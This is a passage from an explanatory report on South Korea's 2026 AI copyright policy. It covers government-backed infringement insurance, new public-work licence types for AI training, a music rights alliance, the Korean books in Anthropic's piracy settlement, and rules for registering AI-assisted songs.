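Separately, the Science Ministry announced in June that the government would back insurance against copyright claims over AI and help companies buy it, according to 박 (2026) in *'AI가 저작권 침해하면 어쩌지'…AI 정책보험 나온다*. Developers would pay a regular premium, and the insurer would cover damages if their AI infringed copyright.

Insurance could give a cautious startup much of what it wanted from a copyright exception, because it replaces an unknown risk with a known cost. It would also leave creators' rights intact, and a songwriter who won her case would be more likely to be paid by an insurer than by a startup close to bankruptcy.

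Insurers generally do not pay for deliberate wrongdoing, so if a company knowingly trained without a licence, its policy might not cover the claim. If the policy did cover it, and government support made the premium cheaper than a licence, companies would have less reason to pay creators. An insurer could avoid this by charging less to companies that keep good records and buy licences.

The chairman of the Copyright Commission told the Assembly on 12 October that the commission had also set up a mediation panel for AI disputes, according to ZDNet Korea. Mediation is much cheaper than a lawsuit, so it is useful for individual artists. But a developer that refuses to say what it trained on may also be unwilling to settle.

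### Government-owned works

The government acted fastest on works it owns. On 28 January 2026, it settled its plan for opening them to AI training, four weeks before the committee adopted the final AI Action Plan and two months before the deadline.

Public bodies release many of their works under the Korea Open Government License, which comes in several types. Depending on the type, a user may have to name the source, or may not change the work or use it commercially. These conditions are easy for a teacher who copies one map, but awkward for a developer with a million documents from hundreds of offices. The government therefore added two licences, according to The Asia Business Daily's *New "AI Type" Introduced for Public Works... Lowering Barriers for AI Training*:

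- **Type 0** allows any use of a work without conditions, including AI training.
- **The AI Type** keeps a work's existing conditions for ordinary uses but lifts them for AI training.

Suppose a city publishes a history of its old market under a licence that forbids commercial use. If the city adds the AI Type, a company may train a commercial chatbot on the book, but a publisher still may not print and sell it. The ban on commercial use should also still apply if the chatbot later reproduces a whole chapter, because the AI Type covers training but not every use of the finished model.

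The city can give this permission only for material it owns. If a freelance photographer took the pictures and kept the copyright, the city has to ask her first.

This measure takes nothing from private creators and gives small developers free, lawful data. Its benefit is limited because official reports and museum catalogues can teach a model a good deal about Korean law and history, but probably less about how teenagers talk or how to write a funny scene. Developers will still want novels, dramas and online posts for that.

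### What the music and book organizations did next

The Culture Minister, the Science Minister and the committee's vice chair met on 26 February, the day after the final plan, and agreed to work together on reforms that would help both AI and culture, The Asia Business Daily reports. The same day, six music organizations formed an alliance. They represented composers, performers, record producers, entertainment producers and labels, and all but the labels' association had signed the January statement.

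The six called for a ban on AI training without creators' consent, more openness about how AI systems generate content, and a clear distinction between human and AI works. They also agreed to set up a joint task force, a shared fund and a single channel for negotiations, according to Sports Kyunghyang's *Korea Music Copyright Association rallies with one voice for the ‘AI era’* (2026).

The single channel could be the most useful of these, including for AI companies. If the six can sell all the permissions for a recording together, they will answer much of the industry's complaint that licensing takes too long. They will also have more power over the price, since the two composers' societies would no longer compete for the developer's business. The Culture Ministry would need to watch for this when approving their rates.

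The alliance also wants a database built on blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. It would link the separate codes for compositions, recordings and YouTube videos, and track every use of a song in real time. Linking the codes is a good idea because it would show a developer everyone with rights in a recording. Tracking use in AI training is harder, because training happens on a company's own servers and the database would record it only if the company reported it. Blockchain also doesn't ensure that the information entered is correct.

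Book publishers became more active in the autumn, after 21 books by Korean authors, including three by the Nobel laureate Han Kang, appeared on the list of works covered by Anthropic's American settlement over pirated books. The Literature Translation Institute of Korea notified the authors and promised to help them claim compensation, according to *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란* (천영철, 2026).

The settlement gives a rare public figure for what an AI company has agreed to pay for Korean authors' books. The 1.5 billion dollars covers about 480,000 works, an average of roughly 3,100 dollars each. At that rate, the 21 Korean titles would receive about 66,000 dollars before legal fees and any split between authors and publishers. But this is a poor guide to licence prices, because Anthropic was settling claims over pirated copies and the authors did not grant permission for future training. Prices that AI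 companies pay Korean rights holders for licences are hard to find publicly, so a publisher that receives an offer has little to compare it with.

Since early 2026, American and British companies have also asked Kyobo, a large Korean bookseller, for one copy each of large numbers of Korean books. Kyobo suspected that the buyers might use them for AI training and refused to supply them. Other online bookshops received similar inquiries but made no sales.

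Kyobo's refusal may have delayed the buyers, but it can't protect the books for long, because a company can buy the same titles second-hand or in smaller orders from several shops. The Korean Publishers Association began asking booksellers, distributors and publishers about suspicious orders. Another publishers' association issued an appeal for fair payment, which publishers, writers and translators signed from 15 October.

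### The debate over AI songs

By the end of November, much of the attention was on songs made with AI. Edaily's *AI 작곡도 저작권 인정받는다…음저협, 첫 등록 기준 마련* (2026) reports that the Korea Music Copyright Association adopted its first rules for registering such songs in August. The rules accept songs to which a person made a real creative contribution and exclude those that AI made essentially alone. On 29 November, a song with human-written lyrics but an AI-generated melody and voice reached number one on a television music show.

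The next day the association presented a survey of 572 members. *KOMCA seeks rules for AI music* (Park, 2026) reports that nearly half had used AI to make music and another quarter intended to. This complicates the association's position on training, because some members may be using tools trained on other members' songs without permission. Its position is compatible with members' use of AI if the companies behind those tools buy licences, but a complete ban on unlicensed training could take away tools that many composers now use.

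At a forum in the Assembly on 4 December, the association's president made a song with Suno in front of the audience and asked whether this was creation. Participants heard plans for a bill on when AI-assisted works should receive copyright. 권 argues that the bill should also cover lawful training data and payment for the creators of the originals. Including these issues would give the Assembly a reason to return to the question the Culture Ministry has not yet settled, but it could also slow the bill down, as the rewrite of the Copyright Act slowed the exemption proposed in 2021.
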